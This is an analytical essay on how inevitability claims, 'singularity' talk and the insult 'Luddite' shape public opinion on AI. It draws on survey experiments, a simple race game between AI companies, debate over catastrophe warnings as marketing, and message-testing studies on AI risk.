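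The design probably distorts these figures somewhat. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the third group had no article to read. The two article groups ended up with 829 and 877 people, and the third with 1,330. If people who skim feel differently about AI from people who read carefully, part of the gap comes from who stayed in the survey.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI's benefits for the environment, a text about its energy use and emissions, or nothing. The table shows the difference between the average answer of each group that read a text and that of the group that read nothing. Beliefs about the environment and support for regulation were scored from −100 to 100.

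| Question | After the text on benefits | After the text on harms |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | no clear effect | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | no clear effect | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Will you use AI in future? | no clear effect | −9.3 |

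The text on harms changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. This may be partly because most people already favoured regulation, with an average answer of about 42 among those who had read nothing. But an experiment that measured only beliefs would have greatly overestimated the text's effect on people's politics.

Half of the texts named a scientist as the source and half a journalist, which made little difference. People who read any of the texts rated their own knowledge of the subject about four or five points lower afterwards, on a scale of 0 to 100. The text on benefits mostly described energy-saving buildings, yet it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Readers seem to have treated a smart thermostat and ChatGPT as the same kind of thing because both are called AI.

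A single word is more like the sentence tested in 2021 than the article tested in 2024, so hearing "singularity" or "Luddite" once probably changes few minds. But people who follow AI news hear both words repeatedly, and these experiments measured opinions right after one reading.

### Giving up or digging in

In 2013 the writer L. M. Sacasas named a way of talking about technology the "Borg Complex", after the machine-human collective in *Star Trek* that tells its victims resistance is futile. People with the complex claim that a technology cannot be stopped, dismiss worries about it as nostalgia and treat doubt as a sign of backwardness. Claims that a technology is inevitable therefore often come with the insult "Luddite".

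Psychologists have a reason to expect such speeches to backfire. In 1966 Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel someone is taking away a choice become motivated to get it back, and called this reactance. The web essay *Reactance and future narratives* applies his idea to predictions. It cites a 1948 experiment in which factory workers who helped to plan a change in their jobs resisted it much less than workers who were ordered to make the same change. On this view, people hear "AI will replace most jobs, so adapt" as an order and resist it.

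But people also accept things they cannot change. In 2012 the psychologist Kristin Laurin and her colleagues reported that people came to like a lower speed limit if they thought it was certain to take effect, and resented it if they thought it might not. The essay cites a 2025 study that similarly found people reacted more strongly against restrictions they expected than against restrictions already in force. If predictions about AI work the same way, "this will probably happen" should provoke more opposition than "this has already happened", provided people believe the speaker. Altman's "We are past the event horizon" is a claim that the change has already happened.

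The comparison may not hold, because governments impose restrictions, whereas the singularity is a forecast. According to the essay, as of early 2026 nobody had directly tested whether telling people "this future will come" provokes more reactance than telling them "this future could come".

Surveys show that the same person can be both resigned to AI and resistant to it. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 poll of 2,055 British adults. Seventy per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to, and 42 per cent deliberately limited their use of it, so at least 12 per cent were in both groups. In Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire, said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." Her remark sounds resigned, but the British public overwhelmingly favours more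 active regulation.

Critics of AI make inevitability claims too. Saying that AI is bound to destroy most jobs gives listeners as little to do as saying that it is bound to enrich them. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises researchers and campaigners to move away from stories of "inevitable harms" and explain how people can design AI differently. The institute, which studies how to communicate social issues, based its advice on interviews, group discussions and surveys of 8,255 American adults.

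### Rivals who believe in a race

Inevitability claims may have their largest effect on the people who run AI companies. Fisher and Severini warned that belief in an inevitable race could help cause one, and a simple game shows when it would.

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or wait. If both wait, they avoid a dangerous rush and each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. A company that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. Let q be the probability that a company gives to its rival racing. Then

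waiting is worth 3(1 − q)

racing is worth 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q

Waiting is better for a company as long as the chance that its rival will race is below one half. A company that puts the chance at 40 per cent will wait. If a confident forecast raises its estimate to 60 per cent, it will race, and so will a rival that has heard the same forecast. The forecast then comes true because both companies believed it.

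The effect disappears if a company that races alone gets 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 4 − 3q and waiting is worth 3 − 3q, where q is the probability that the rival races. Racing is better whatever the company believes about its rival, so calming expectations would not change its choice. The argument that talk of a race fulfils itself therefore depends on companies preferring a shared pause to winning alone.

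Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. This is weak evidence for the first version of the game, because a company that hoped to win alone could say the same thing without giving anything up. Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, write that "there are no inevitable technologies", since people make every decision along the way. They are right that people decide, but in either version of the game, both companies can choose freely and still reach an outcome that both would want to change.

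Forecasts and the belief in a race have both influenced how people developed technology. Moore's Law began as a forecast, and from the 1990s chip makers and their suppliers published joint plans based on it, so each firm could invest on the assumption that the others would keep pace. The plans also relied on it being physically possible to keep improving chips. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 American investigators found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the American project continued because by then there were other reasons to finish it.

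### Being called a Luddite, and answering to it

An insult can change what people say without changing what they think. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued that people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and silences more of them. Later researchers have generally found the effect to be small. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so the label "Luddite" has plainly not silenced them. The label could matter more in a meeting at a software company, where people with doubts about AI are outnumbered and may fear for their chances of promotion.

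The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues published the best-known experiments on adopting an insult, ten in all, in 2013. They found that people were more willing to describe themselves with a derogatory word for their group when the group had power. People who called themselves by the word felt more powerful afterwards. Observers saw them and their group as more powerful, and judged the word less harshly.

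This fits the revival of "Luddite" in 2026, when critics of AI had large majorities behind them on data centres. But the slurs in this research mostly refer to things like race or sexuality, which people cannot easily leave behind, while members of the Luddite Club choose to be Luddites and can stop. Observers in the experiments also came to see the groups as stronger, which doesn't mean they thought the groups were right. People who use "Luddite" as an insult mean that their opponents are ignorant, and observers could see a movement as strong and still think it ignorant.

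Listeners may not agree that the word is an insult. The linguist Adam Cooper told Stening that whether it is dismissive or derogatory is probably "in the eye of the beholder".

### Alarm as advertising

AI companies often warn that their own products could be catastrophic, and some critics think these warnings are good for business. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt made this charge against Sam Altman in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, under the heading "AI Panic Marketing". The fullest version is in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), by Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental impact of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix.

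The sociologist Stanley Cohen set out the theory of moral panic in 1972, in a book about mods and rockers, two British youth groups who fought at seaside resorts. In Cohen's account, a panic begins with a fairly minor incident that the media exaggerate. Politicians and other public figures, whom he called moral entrepreneurs, condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values. Experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities bring in new laws or surveillance that often outlast the panic. The targets, or "folk devils", usually come from groups with little power, and the fuss about them distracts the public from the deeper problems behind its anxiety.

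Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI companies have reversed this pattern. In their account, the leading alarmists are the companies' own chief executives, scientists and investors, and the folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of the product they sell. A company that says its technology could destroy civilisation "implicitly certifies its immense power, inevitability, and, therefore, market value", they write. It can then ask for more money to build the technology safely before a rival or a foreign country does, and support licensing rules that smaller competitors cannot afford.

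They think the vagueness of the word "AI" helps companies. The word covers everything from small programs that detect breast cancer to the largest chatbots, so companies can defend new data centres for chatbots by pointing to what much smaller programs do for climate research. Protesters who denounce "AI" as a single menace reinforce the impression that it is all one thing. Brodeur's participants wanted chatbots more after reading about efficient buildings, which is good evidence that people do lump these technologies together.

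Better definitions seem to help a little. In FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21 per cent of participants said after the experiment that their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions taught people that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to think of it as conscious.

People with opposite views of AI argue that talk of its dangers benefits the companies building it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI to large online audiences, wants faster development. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he accuses big companies of stressing danger to promote the power of their technology and to block free, open-source competitors. A law professor wrote in Undark about a statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The professor thought most of the signatories were sincere, but expected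 a public fixation on extinction to benefit the industry.

The warnings may be true, so this is hard to call a moral panic. Alarm is a moral panic only if it far exceeds the harm, so Luccioni and LaCroix need to show that the danger is small. They mostly take this for granted, calling the catastrophe "speculative" and saying that superintelligence may never exist. To show that the benefits of AI are unproven, they cite a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, in which programmers expected the tools to make them faster but took 19 per cent longer. By November 2026, METR had concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

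Their list of alarmists also leaves out Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky, who don't sell chatbots. Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the industry's main business. A warning can also be both true and profitable. A better test of a company's sincerity is whether it makes the sacrifices its warning calls for, such as delaying a release.

Luccioni and LaCroix also say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms such as pollution, exploited workers and surveillance. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Gilardi concluded that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or,'" the University of Zurich reports. The experiments measured only individuals' worries, so they don't rule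 out that politicians and newspapers, with limited time and space, neglect one subject for the other.

These experiments also don't show whether warnings make a product look more valuable. Brodeur's text on harms made people less inclined to use AI, but harms such as high electricity use don't suggest superhuman power. Investors are the people most likely to be impressed by danger, and a survey of the public cannot measure what they think.

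### Which warnings make people act

Campaigners have tested warnings of extinction and found that they are not the messages that move people most. This suggests that the public is not in a panic about superintelligence.

In a study published in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the scores as 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure combines people who read about different harms, so it reflects how ready Britons are to sign more than the effect of any one message.

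*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk did worst, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The two studies disagree about which warning works best, perhaps because they offered different choices. The usual explanation for the poor showing of existential risk is that people find it hard to imagine their own extinction or to see what they could do about it, whereas they can picture a nearby data centre and vote against it.

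The forum post compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since travelling to a march takes far more effort than signing a petition.

Messages that raise concern about AI do not always raise support for action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a study of 1,200 Americans in which a fearful message did most to make the risk seem serious, but a more hopeful one did more to increase support for regulation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that, among 1,794 people in three countries, stories about harm from AI raised more concern when they had an identifiable victim than when they gave statistics.

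American focus groups suggest the same thing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports sessions in July and August in which people used a dial to record their reactions as they listened. The case for safety rules that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the Hugging Face break-in, and ended with catastrophe. The groups were small and had no random assignment, so they are more useful for suggesting messages than for measuring their effect.

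Ng objects that organisations are searching for whatever will turn people against AI, and he is right that they are searching. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, Social Change Lab's director asked for money to identify messages that AI safety campaigners could use immediately. But the results showed that the warnings that move people most concern pollution, jobs and children. This is awkward for those campaigners, many of whom care most about extinction, and it counts against the idea that companies' talk of catastrophe has captured the public. These concerns are close to what Luccioni and LaCroix want people to discuss.

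### Testing the two words themselves

These experiments compared whole messages, and none isolated the effect of "Luddite" or "singularity". A direct test would have to separate the effect of each word from that of the claim it expresses.

To test "Luddite", researchers could show participants a short news report in which a resident asks her council to delay a data centre. In one version a developer calls her a critic of the project, and in another a Luddite. In a third he spells out the insult, saying that she fears technology and does not understand it. In a fourth she calls herself a Luddite before anyone else can. Comparing the second and third would show whether the word does more damage than the insult it abbreviates. Comparing the first and fourth would show whether adopting the name helps.

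Participants could then sign a petition supporting her. Half of them, chosen at random, would learn that their neighbours could see their names. A drop in only the public signatures would mean that the label "Luddite" had stopped people who still agreed with her from saying so, while a drop in private signatures too would mean that it had changed minds.

The test would need a lot of people. Suppose 25 per cent sign after one version and 30 per cent after another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers need in each group about

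n = 7.84 × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Testing four versions with two kinds of petition takes eight groups, or about 10,000 people in total. The groups would have to be twice as large to detect a five-point gap between the effects on public and private signatures. Social Change Lab planned eight groups for its study. If it kept to that plan, each had about 430 people, enough to detect a difference in signatures of about eight points but not five.

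To test the word "singularity", researchers could have one group read that AI research is speeding up, a second read that it is speeding up and that soon nobody will be able to predict or control the results, and a third read that we have entered the singularity. They could ask each group how capable AI is and whether laws can still affect it, then ask again a month later to see whether any effect lasted. Replacing "will" with "could" in half of the texts would also test the prediction about reactance. A separate version could ask professional investors how much they would pay for shares in a company whose chief executive had issued the warning.

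No survey could test whether talk of an AI race changes what AI companies do, because a few dozen people make those decisions. Historians would need the companies' internal records to see what each company expected its rivals to do when it decided to go ahead.
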